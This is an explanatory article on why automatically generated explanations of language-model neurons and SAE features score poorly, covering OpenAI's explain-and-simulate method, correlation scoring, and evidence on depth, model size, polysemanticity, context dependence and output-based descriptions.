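# Why Automatic Neuron Explanations Score Poorly in Large Models, and Whether Revision or Stronger Explainers Can Help

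## How is a neuron explained automatically, and how is the explanation scored?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a whole word or part of one. For example, "togetherness" may split into the tokens "together" and "ness". Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and revise that list in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then works on each token separately.

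The MLP consists of several thousand units, and these are the neurons of this subject. A neuron multiplies the token's list of numbers by its own weights, adds up the products, and puts the sum through a simple curve that leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The result is one number for that token, the neuron's activation:

$$a = g(w \cdot x + b)$$

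Here $x$ is the token's list of numbers, $w$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $g$ is the curve. The activation controls how much the neuron adds to the token's list for later layers to use. The neuron adds almost nothing at tokens where its activation is near zero, so a natural way to study it is to look at the tokens where its activation is high and ask what they have in common.

People used to explain neurons by hand. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that researchers want to look inside a model because its outputs may not show whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. But even GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was already old by then, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. At ten minutes a neuron, one person would need about 25 years of full-time work to describe them all, and the models that raise safety concerns are far larger. OpenAI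 also wanted AI systems to eventually take over part of alignment research, and describing neurons seemed likely to get easier for them as they improved.

### Explaining and simulating

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. The explainer writes a short description of what a neuron responds to. The simulator reads only that description and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.

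The first step uses only the subject model. The researchers run a large collection of text through it, record every neuron's activation on every token, and select the excerpts that contain each neuron's highest activations, called its exemplars. Accounts of the procedure give different numbers. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the model's training data, with the top five going to the explainer. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university course notes, reports 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. The figures from Lee and colleagues are probably right, since they modified OpenAI's own code for their experiments, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also reports five exemplars of 64 tokens. The figures in the course notes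 seem to have come from a later adaptation of the method, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which takes excerpts from 50,000 lines of web text and ranks the top 20, but shows GPT-4 only five of them.

Before showing an exemplar to the explainer, the method sets negative activations to zero and rescales the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The prompt lists the excerpt one token per line, with each token's value beside it. Zhang and Wang report that for neurons active on fewer than a fifth of tokens, the prompt singles out the tokens with non-zero values, so that GPT-4 does not have to find them among many zeros.

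The prompt also contains a few sample neurons with their explanations, to show GPT-4 what kind of answer to give. One sample includes the phrase "the sense of togetherness in our town is strong". The neuron's activation, before rescaling, is 1 on "together", 2 on "ness", 0.5 on "town", 0.23 on "our", and zero on everything else. The explanation is "phrases related to community". GPT-4's answers are typically also a few words long and describe the text that activates the neuron, but not the neuron's effect on the model's output.

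Listing a number for every token makes prompts long. Lee and colleagues measured an average of 2,338 tokens per explanation, and most of the models they used could take in only about 4,096, which left little room to show the explainer more exemplars. Their own shortest format, which put brackets around the highly activating tokens and left out the numbers, needed 886 tokens.

In the simulation step, the simulator receives the explanation and some new excerpts, without their activations, and predicts a value from 0 to 10 for each token. Asking for these values one at a time would be slow, so the standard version of the procedure gets them all from a single pass. The prompt shows the word "unknown" in place of each activation. In the sample neurons, the activations also begin as "unknown" but switch to real numbers partway through, which leads the simulator to give some probability to a number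 at every position. The predicted activation is the average of the possible values, weighted by these probabilities. For example, if the simulator puts 70% on 0, 20% on 5 and 10% on 10, the predicted activation is 2.

This trick needs access to the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not offer to the public for GPT-4 in 2023. Outside researchers who wanted to copy the method therefore had to use a weaker simulator. Lee and colleagues and the sparse autoencoder paper both used versions of GPT-3.5.

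### The correlation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. Write $a_i$ for the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ for the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages over all the tokens in the test. Then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

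The numerator is large when the simulated values are above their average on the same tokens where the real values are above theirs. The denominator adjusts for the spread of each set of values, which keeps the score between −1 and 1. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron's behaviour scores about 0.

Here is an invented example, with six tokens and three candidate explanations.

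| Token | Real activation | "Boats and ships" | "Fishing and boats" | "Ports" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fishing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| boat | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harbour | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| early | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.97** | **0.56** | **0.05** |

For "boats and ships", the real and simulated values both average 10/6, or about 1.67. The top of the fraction is 63.3. The squared deviations sum to 51.3 for the real values and 83.3 for the simulated ones, and the square root of their product is 65.4. The score is therefore 63.3/65.4, or 0.97. The explanation does not account for the weak activation on "harbour", but this lowers the score only slightly.

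"Fishing and boats" is broader, so it finds the right token but adds a false alarm of the same size. The numerator falls to 46.7 and the denominator rises to 82.7, for a score of 0.56. "Ports" correctly picks out a minor token on which the neuron is active but misses the main one, and scores only 0.05. Because the formula multiplies deviations, a few large activations dominate the result, and an explanation scores well mainly by getting those right without raising many false alarms.

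Each score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling. A score of 0.97 corresponds to 94% of the variation, 0.8 to 64%, and 0.56 to 31 or 32%. OpenAI treated 0.8 as a success, reasoning that such an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Just over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, and the great majority scored poorly.

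A simulator that predicts 0 for all six tokens is exactly right on four of them, and for a neuron that is rarely active it would be right nearly all the time. Scoring by the percentage of tokens predicted correctly would therefore give this simulator a high score, even though a constant prediction carries no information about when the neuron is active. The correlation is undefined for any constant prediction, because every $s_i$ equals $\bar s$ and the numerator and denominator are both zero.

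The correlation also ignores the overall scale. Predicting 5 on "boat" instead of 10 would leave the first score at 0.97. This is convenient because the 0-to-10 scale is arbitrary, but it means an explanation can get a perfect score even when the simulator is wrong about how strong the activations are. Bills and colleagues considered a stricter test, an ablation score that puts the simulated activations back into the subject model, but it took too much compute to run on everything.

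### Which text to score on

The score depends heavily on which excerpts the simulator has to predict. Random-only scoring uses randomly drawn excerpts, five of them in OpenAI's procedure. This tests the explanation on the kind of text the model ordinarily processes, but it works badly for neurons that are rarely active, because the sample may contain no activity to predict. Five excerpts of 64 tokens make 320 tokens. If a neuron is active on one token in 10,000, and its activity is spread evenly through the text, such a sample has only about a 3% chance of containing an active token.

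Top-and-random scoring mixes five of the neuron's most activating excerpts with five random ones. The top excerpts ensure that the sample includes strongly active tokens, and the random ones test whether the explanation also applies to text that doesn't activate the neuron. Zhang and Wang note that this biases the score somewhat towards the neuron's strongest activations. The sparse autoencoder paper still uses this method because its samples contain only 640 tokens. Random excerpts alone would be better with a large enough sample, according to the paper, but at that size they would probably miss the high activations of all but the most common units.

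In the sparse autoencoder version, the strongly activating excerpts used for scoring are different from those shown to the explainer. Otherwise, an explainer could score well by listing the words it had seen. Both sets still come from the top of the neuron's activation range, so a pattern that appears only among weaker activations is unlikely to affect the score.

Much later work starts from the same neurons because OpenAI released its explanations and the data behind them. The repository's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*, lists top-activating excerpts for each neuron, samples from several levels of activation, and a completely random sample. It also includes a correction from August 2023, because the team had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different version of the curve $g$ than the correct one. In GPT-2 small, a smaller model from the same family,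 half of the recorded activations were off by less than 0.009 and one in a thousand by more than about 0.17. The team described the model's behaviour as very similar with either version. The explanations for GPT-2 small also came from a somewhat different method, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL.

### Polysemantic neurons and SAE features

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, whereas the discussion so far has assumed one thing that a short phrase can name. Zhang and Wang give the hypothetical case of a neuron that is active on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles. An explanation that names only Socrates will miss half of the behaviour, and a vaguer one that covers both, such as "proper names", will predict activity on many tokens where the neuron is inactive.

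One response has been to explain something other than neurons. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item in the dictionary is an SAE feature, and the hope is that each will stand for a single concept. In symbols, the SAE approximates a token's activations $\phi(x)$ as

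$$\hat\phi(x) = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b_d$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active on the token. Nearly all the $f_i(x)$ should be zero for any given token. Since $f_i(x)$ is one number per token, just like a neuron's activation, the explainer and simulator can treat it in exactly the same way.

SAEs also make the problem of scale worse, because an SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to inspect. Simulating every token for that many features takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper from the research group EleutherAI, therefore proposes scores that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing, in which a judge sorts or checks whole excerpts instead.

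Simulation is still used. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, offers OpenAI's explanation method, adapted for newer models, on its *oai_token-act-pair* page. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores SAE features by the correlation between real activations and predictions on a 0-to-10 scale, with Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator. The formula is the same as in 2023, but the simulator has changed, and often the choice of text has too. Either change can make two papers' simulation scores differ even when the explanations are the same.

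## Do scores fall in later layers and in larger models?

The average score in OpenAI's 2023 run on GPT-2 XL was 0.151, as quoted in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). An explanation with that score accounts for about 2% of the variation in its neuron's activations. Only about one neuron in 300 reached 0.8.

Scores fell from the early layers of GPT-2 XL to the later ones, and they were also lower for larger subject models. Atkinson and Feucht wrote that scores "plummet" as model size increases. OpenAI suggested that the method may do badly on larger models because later layers are harder to explain.

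Depth can explain why larger models score lower only if a neuron's score depends on the number of layers below it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and GPT-2 XL has 48. Suppose (with invented numbers) that scores start at 0.30 in the first layer and drop by 0.005 with each further layer. GPT-2 small would then average about 0.27 and GPT-2 XL about 0.18, even though the first 12 layers of both are equally easy to explain. If scores instead fell from 0.30 in the first layer to 0.10 in the last, however many layers there were, both models would average 0.20, and depth would not explain a difference between them. Larger models are also wider, with 6,400 neurons per layer in GPT-2 XL and 3,072 in GPT-2 small, so width could affect scores too.

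### Evidence for a fall with depth

Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 highest-scoring GPT-2 XL neurons in OpenAI's data, which score from 0.83 to 0.98, are in the first few layers. The number spikes in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from 0). The spike doesn't quite show that the text activating layer 1 is easier to explain on average, as they conclude. Even if all 1,000 neurons were in layer 1, they would make up less than 16% of it, and the rest could be as poorly explained as neurons in other layers. For another experiment, Lee and colleagues drew 20 neurons that had scored above 0.35 from each of the 48 layers, so even the last layers have at least that many.

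Bills and colleagues also compared GPT-4's explanations, layer by layer, with a method that uses no explanations. They made a table of each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary, then predicted its activations on new text by looking up each token and ignoring the surrounding words. In a hybrid method, GPT-4 wrote its explanation from the table's top entries.

A table like this predicts a neuron well if the neuron responds to particular words, and badly if it depends on context. Imagine a neuron whose activation on "bank" is 10 when the text is about rivers and 0 when it is about money, and suppose that a quarter of all occurrences are about rivers. The table will then predict 2.5 on every "bank". If $q$ is the share of the token's occurrences that activate the neuron, and the token is rare, the table's simulation score is

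$$r \approx \sqrt{q}$$

which is 0.5 in this case. If only one occurrence in 25 is about rivers, the score drops to 0.2. An explanation that names words without their context has much the same weakness, so scores should fall with depth if later neurons depend more on context.

SAE features do seem to change in this way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. For each feature, they took the excerpts that activate it most and worked out the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

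$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3 if it spreads evenly over eight. In the trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, so later features were less tied to single tokens. In copies of the models with random weights, the entropy was generally lower and the features did not become more complex with depth. The models therefore seem to learn this change, although nobody has shown that their neurons change in the same way.

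Scores also fell with depth in a different kind of model, when measured without a simulator. In *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language With Language Models* (2023), Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues introduced SASC ("Summarize and Score"). It can explain anything that turns text into a single number, such as a neuron or a voxel, which is a small block of the brain in a scan taken while a person takes in language.

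SASC first runs short sequences of words through the unit and collects those that activate it most. A helper language model summarises what they have in common, and the summary is the explanation. The helper then writes new texts that fit the explanation, and the score compares the unit's output $f$ on these texts with its output on unrelated text:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean } f(\text{fitting text}) - \text{mean } f(\text{unrelated text})}{\sigma_f}$$

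Here $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the unit's output. A score of 1 means that text written to fit the explanation raises the output by one standard deviation.

Singh and colleagues first tested SASC on artificial units whose correct explanations they knew. It recovered 88% of the explanations, and about 67% when they restricted the text it could search or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht note that the text came from the same dataset as the artificial units, which may have made the task easier. Singh and colleagues then used SASC on BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes a whole passage at once instead of from left to right. They explained items from a learned dictionary, a forerunner of SAE features, and the scores fell in later layers. Explanations for early layers scored far higher than those for brain voxels, and explanations for middle layers scored about the same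 as those for voxels.

This fall can't come from the simulator or the correlation, because SASC uses neither. It might come from the short sequences, since a unit that responds to the topic of a whole paragraph may show nothing distinctive on a few words. If such units are more common in later layers, SASC will miss more of them there. Longer sequences take more compute.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* adds weaker evidence from small Pythia models. In the early layers, its SAE features scored far above several other ways of dividing up a layer's activations. By layer 4 they scored only about as well as the best alternative, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. However, their lead could shrink without their scores falling. One possible reason the paper gives for the smaller lead is that SAEs themselves work less well in later layers.

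### Evidence against a steady fall

Choi and colleagues at Transluce explained every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The average score fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again. They found the same general shape on a sample of 2,000 neurons with each of three explainers: GPT-4o-mini, a version of GPT-4o-mini they had trained on good explanations, and a small Llama model trained in a similar way. The dip is therefore unlikely to be specific to one explainer. However, they scored all three explainers with the same method, which could still have affected the pattern.

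In layers 14 to 18 and in the last two layers, 30 and 31, the scores have two peaks, so these layers contain one group of neurons that the method explains well and another that it explains much less well. An average that falls between the peaks describes few of the neurons. The average can also rise because more neurons have joined the upper group, even if those in the lower group are no easier to explain. In OpenAI's data, by contrast, the most common score in most layers was close to 0.

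For SAE features, the trend can be the opposite. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used detection and fuzzing to score about 300 features per layer in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Scores were lowest in the earliest layers and flat after the first few. In GPT-2 XL, by contrast, the early layers hold most of the best-explained neurons.

The two results are compatible because they concern different units. Each layer of Gemma has its own SAE, so a low score in an early layer may come from the SAE rather than the model. Detection is also less demanding than simulation, because the judge only has to decide whether an excerpt activates the feature, not which token activates it or how strongly. If later features are harder to link to a specific token but still easy to recognise by topic, detection scores could stay level while simulation scores fall. However, fuzzing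 does test the choice of token, and its scores also stayed level.

### Why averages from different papers cannot be compared

Llama-3.1-8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, yet its explanations scored about four times as high on average. The two projects differed in much more than the size of the subject model, so this gap is weak evidence against OpenAI's size trend.

| | GPT-2 XL (2023) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) |
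|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 307,200 in 48 layers | 458,752 in 32 layers |
| Source of the excerpts | the model's training data | web text and chatbot conversations |
| Excerpts used for scoring | 5 random, alone or with 5 top | 5 random and 20 top |
| Simulator | GPT-4, given a prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task |
| Average score | 0.151 | 0.61, on 100 random neurons |

One difference is in the neurons themselves. A neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums together, after putting one of them through a curve:

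$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is the token's list of numbers and SiLU is a curve much like the one in GPT-2. The second sum can be negative, so the neuron can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and the two may occur on different kinds of text. One neuron is most negative on text about places in the Pacific Northwest and most positive on text with phrases such as "east coast". Choi and colleagues explained the positive and negative activations separately, so each explanation had to cover only one of the two.

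They also had the explainer write 25 explanations for each half and kept the one with the highest score, which can raise the score a great deal. They show five explanations for one neuron in the last layer, with scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The average is about 0.25, but keeping only the best gives 0.86.

The simulator also affects scores. When an ordinary prompted model replaced the trained one, the average for the same 100 neurons fell from 0.61 to 0.38. That is still well above 0.151, but the neurons, excerpts and selection still differ from OpenAI's. Choi and colleagues warn that many differences between the setups could account for the gap, and they emphasize comparisons within their own work over absolute scores.

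The choice of text can change the average score considerably even when everything else stays the same. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* scored SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-160M on four collections of text: the Pile (Pythia's training data), general web pages, Wikipedia, and computer code. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, a difference nearly as large as OpenAI's average score for GPT-2 XL. Some of the difference may be real, since a feature for Wikipedia headings will behave differently on code. But scores for individual features were also inconsistent between the Pile and the web pages, which are both general text.

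Comparisons between layers within one project are much safer, because every layer goes through the same procedure. Errors on individual neurons also tend to cancel out when scores are averaged over thousands of neurons. Lists of the best-explained units are less reliable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* drew new excerpts from the same collection and found that the ten or twenty features with the highest simulation scores overlapped with the previous ones about as little as chance would predict. Neurons in GPT-2 XL may behave differently from these features, but the top 1,000 probably includes some that scored high by chance because of the excerpts drawn for them. But chance alone would not put most of the top 1,000 in the first few layers.

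### Size within one family of models

A good test of the size trend would score neurons from several models of one design, trained on the same data, using the same explainer, simulator and kind of text. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for ordinary language models with simulation scoring. Two studies have done parts of it, and scores rose with size in both.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and scored 100 features from each SAE by fuzzing. Llama-3.1-70B wrote and judged all the explanations. Scores rose with the size of the subject model, but they also rose in copies of the models with random weights, so the rise can't depend on anything that larger models learn. Heap and colleagues suspect that it comes from the SAEs, each of which had 64 times as many features as the model has numbers per token. That makes 32,768 features for the smallest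 model and 262,144 for the largest. When an SAE has more features, each one can be more specific and therefore easier to recognise. The result is weak evidence about neurons, which are part of the model and don't become more specific when a researcher chooses a larger SAE.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is mainly about a transformer that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time, but it did score neurons in ordinary dense models of three widths for comparison. GPT-4o-mini described the excerpts that most activated each of 100 random neurons per model. It then used each description to sort 20 new excerpts into ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores rose with width, from 0.565 in the narrowest model to 0.605 in one four times as wide and 0.667 in one 32 times as wide.

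The first two figures are too close to tell apart with 100 neurons each, since the 95% confidence interval for the narrowest model runs from 0.51 to 0.61. The difference between the narrowest and widest models is probably real. But all three scores are low, and the models are experimental and differ in width, whereas models in a family like GPT-2 get both deeper and wider as they grow.

Comparing models from different families doesn't isolate the effect of size. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* also scored neurons in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, counting a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active there. The median fuzzing score was 0.62 in Gemma and 0.55 in Llama, compared with 0.51 for randomly assigned explanations. The two models are almost the same size, so something else must account for the difference, which is large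 enough to hide a moderate effect of size.

### How firm the two trends are

Neuron explanation scores clearly fall with depth in GPT-2 XL, where OpenAI scored every neuron in every layer, but this pattern does not hold for all transformers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score falls over only the first third of the layers. NeuronScope is a system for revising explanations, and the scores of its first drafts fall with depth in Gemma-2-2B, stay flat in Qwen3-4B and zigzag in Llama-3.1-8B. Two projects found differently shaped curves for nearly the same Llama model, so some of the shape must come from the method. Scores for SAE features follow no common pattern with depth either.

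The only evidence that scores fall in larger models comes from OpenAI's 2023 experiments. Nobody seems to have repeated them on newer models, and the higher scores for Llama don't refute them, because so much else changed too. OpenAI suggested that scores fall because larger models have more layers, but this explanation looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Llama's last layers score better than its middle layers, so a model with more layers need not have a lower average. The results at different widths in *Sparse Transformer* give some reason to think that extra neurons per layer are not the cause, but three small-scale comparisons aren't enough to establish this for full-sized models.

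## What makes some neurons hard to explain from the text they respond to?

When OpenAI published its scores, it suggested several reasons why a short sentence might not capture a neuron. The neuron might represent many distinct concepts, or a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The method also ignored the neuron's effect on the model's output. Dependence on context may also matter. These causes overlap, and some could explain why most scores were low without explaining why they fell in later layers.

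### Several triggers in one neuron

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. For example, four neurons can form six pairs, so a model that used one pair per concept could store six concepts, with each neuron active for three of them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes this as an efficient use of limited parameters that leaves individual neurons entangled.

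A simple calculation illustrates how much this can lower a score. Suppose a neuron has $K$ triggers. Each occurs on a share $p$ of all tokens, no two occur on the same token, and each gives an activation of 1. The explanation names $m$ of them, and a perfect simulator predicts 1 on those and 0 everywhere else. The average real activation is then $Kp$ and the average prediction is $mp$. The average of their product is also $mp$, because the neuron is active wherever the simulator predicts activity. On random text, the correlation is therefore

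$$r = \frac{mp - Kp \cdot mp}{\sqrt{Kp(1-Kp)}\,\sqrt{mp(1-mp)}} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{K}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-Kp}{1-mp}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{K}}$$

The last step holds when the triggers are rare, since $Kp$ and $mp$ are then close to 0. An explanation that correctly names one trigger out of five scores only 0.45. Naming three gives 0.77, so an explanation must name four to reach OpenAI's threshold of 0.8. For missing triggers alone to lower the score to 0.151, the average for GPT-2 XL, a neuron would need about 44 triggers and an explanation that named only one.

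A vaguer explanation may not score higher. One that covers all five triggers also scores 0.45 if the neuron is active on only one in five of the tokens it predicts. Neurons with unequal triggers are easier to explain. If one trigger gives twice the activation of each of the other four, naming it alone scores about 0.71, because the correlation depends on squared activations.

These figures don't apply to top-and-random scoring, which selects half its excerpts for their high activations. If one trigger is stronger than the others, it may fill all five top excerpts, and the other four triggers are probably too rare to appear in the random ones. An explanation that names only the strongest trigger could then score close to 1. If all five triggers are equally strong, there is about a 33% chance ($0.8^5$) that none of the top excerpts contains the one the explanation names, and the score will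 then be around 0.

The exemplars shown to the explainer can hide triggers in the same way. In July 2024, EleutherAI found that explanations written from only the top excerpts were narrow and did worse across the full range of activations than those written from a broader sample. Most methods also produce just one explanation per unit. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) criticises this because even SAE features, which often score higher than neurons, can reflect several concepts. *NeuronScope* (2026) looks for a neuron's separate triggers before describing it.

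Polysemantic neurons probably account for many of the low scores, but they explain the fall with depth less convincingly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for more than 100 features in the neurons of seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. Many early-layer neurons responded to large collections of unrelated short phrases, and the study concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers use superposition more than the rest. In GPT-2 XL, however, the early layers contain most of the best-explained neurons. This conflict isn't decisive, because the conclusion about the first quarter rests partly on weight statistics and toy models, and GPT-2 XL was not among the seven models. Top-and-random scoring could also have missed many of the early neurons' triggers.

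### Dependence on context

Dependence on context better matches the fall in explanation scores with depth. EleutherAI tested this on 1,000 SAE features from GPT-2. It first selected those with at most 20 distinct tokens among the top 80% of their activations. It then placed each of these tokens among 19 random ones and checked whether the feature was still active. A feature that stayed active needs only the token, so a short list of words can describe it. Such features made up a substantial share of those in the early layers. Heap and colleagues also found that feature activations in Pythia spread over more tokens in later layers. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that later units depend more on context, although both concern SAE features rather than neurons.

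Some neurons depend on context even in a model's first layer. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found hundreds of them in GPT-2 small. Several attention heads in that layer (parallel units that perform attention) spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Gibson showed that their combined output is close to a weighted sum in which each earlier token raises or lowers a neuron's activation by a certain amount, and calculated those amounts from the model's weights and a single sample text.

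Neuron 704 appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. "British", "colour" and "NHS" push its activation in one direction, and "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it in the other. Gibson did this calculation with "the" as the current token, so the neuron can respond differently to the same word depending on who seems to have written the text. An explainer that sees 64 tokens may find "the" but no word that shows which kind of English it is reading. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used excerpts of only 32 tokens and left features that depend on longer stretches of text for future work.

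Bills and colleagues also found context-sensitive neurons, including one that responds to breaks in a pattern. Almost any token can break a pattern, so a list of the tokens that activate this neuron would be of little use. They also noticed that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad, as would be expected if GPT-4 named the activating words but missed the condition under which the neuron responds to them.

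### Neurons whose role lies in the output

OpenAI's explanations leave out a neuron's effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops could cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it could count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would score equally well in both cases. For some units, called output features, the effect is also much easier to describe than the text that activates them.

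EleutherAI found a feature that was hard to explain from the text it responds to while explaining a set of SAE features in a Pythia model, which are involved in guessing people's professions from their biographies. The feature, L4_12420, is active on punctuation and on function words, such as prepositions and conjunctions. The explainer, Llama 3 70B, found no pattern in these tokens or in the ones before them. But EleutherAI had also given it a list of the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, which included "her", "she" and "herself". Llama then revised its explanation to mention female pronouns.

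*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a similar feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Amplifying it makes the model write words related to reputation. The feature is active where such words are likely to come next, but these contexts have no simple description. Its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The same paper uses the feature to argue that output features will be a growing problem for explanations based on inputs. The model uses all the layers up to the feature to compute whether a word about reputation is likely. An explanation based on the text has to approximate that computation in a sentence, which should get harder as models become more capable, though the feature's effect on the output may stay simple.

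However, an explanation can leave out the computation. For example, "active before words about reputation" leaves the simulator, which is itself a language model, to predict where such words are likely. This will work if the simulator's next-word predictions resemble the subject model's. The explainer also has to identify that the exemplars share likely next words, which Llama did for L4_12420 only after it was given the list.

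Output features are unlikely to account for most low scores. For features in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the same paper compared fuzzing scores for explanations based on inputs with scores for explanations based on the feature's effect on the model's output. The correlation was slightly negative, so features with poor input explanations were only a little more likely than others to have good output explanations.

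A neuron with a single output role can look polysemantic, as some neurons in GPT-2 do. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) compared the output weights of neurons in GPT-2 Large with the model's vector for each token in its vocabulary. The neurons that matched a token most closely were mostly in the later layers. One of them promotes "number". One attention head activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "debuted at number one", and another does so in phrases about identification, such as "passport number". Exemplars for this neuron would show at least two kinds of text, even though it promotes a single word.

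The contexts are often less consistent than this. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each attention head was active, then use that description to predict the head's activity on new text. The average score was about 0.575, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### How the balance shifts with depth

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the input and output roles of 100 SAE features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its output weights promote most. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how strongly the model predicts a token from the list when they amplify the feature after the words "In my experience,".

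Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to show the reverse, and those in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both. A layer 8 feature that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

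This shift in role doesn't by itself make a feature hard to explain from text, so it isn't enough to explain why later layers score worse. Detection and fuzzing scores for Gemma 2 9B features stayed flat after the first few layers, even in the layers where Arad and colleagues' input scores dropped to near zero. A low input score means only that a feature is active on different words from the ones it promotes, and the words it is active on may still be easy to describe.

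### Descriptions based on the output

If the trouble is that explainers see only half of what a unit does, they could be shown the other half. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. VocabProj takes the vector $v$ that a unit adds to the token's list of numbers and applies the model's own last step to it, which turns a list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

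$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the scores. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, then describes the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. TokenChange amplifies the unit while the model reads 32 short random texts, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most. Both methods take far less compute than searching a large collection of text for exemplars.

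Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description of a unit in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the unit according to the description and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the first five give a higher average activation. In the output test, the model being studied writes text with the unit amplified, and then with each of two random units amplified. GPT-4o mini has to pick the text that fits the description, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

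For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from exemplars passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The other methods did better on the output test. For SAE features on the residual stream (the list of numbers that represents a token as it passes between layers) of Gemma 2 2B, descriptions from exemplars passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for VocabProj and 55% for TokenChange. Across models, the gaps between exemplars and the other methods reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence improved the Gemma results on both tests by 6 to 10% over the best single method.

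The 86% is compatible with low simulation scores because the input test is much more lenient. If a neuron has five triggers, a description that names one of them will usually pass, since the sentences that fit the description contain that trigger and the neutral ones probably contain none. VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones, which agrees with the shift Arad and colleagues measured.

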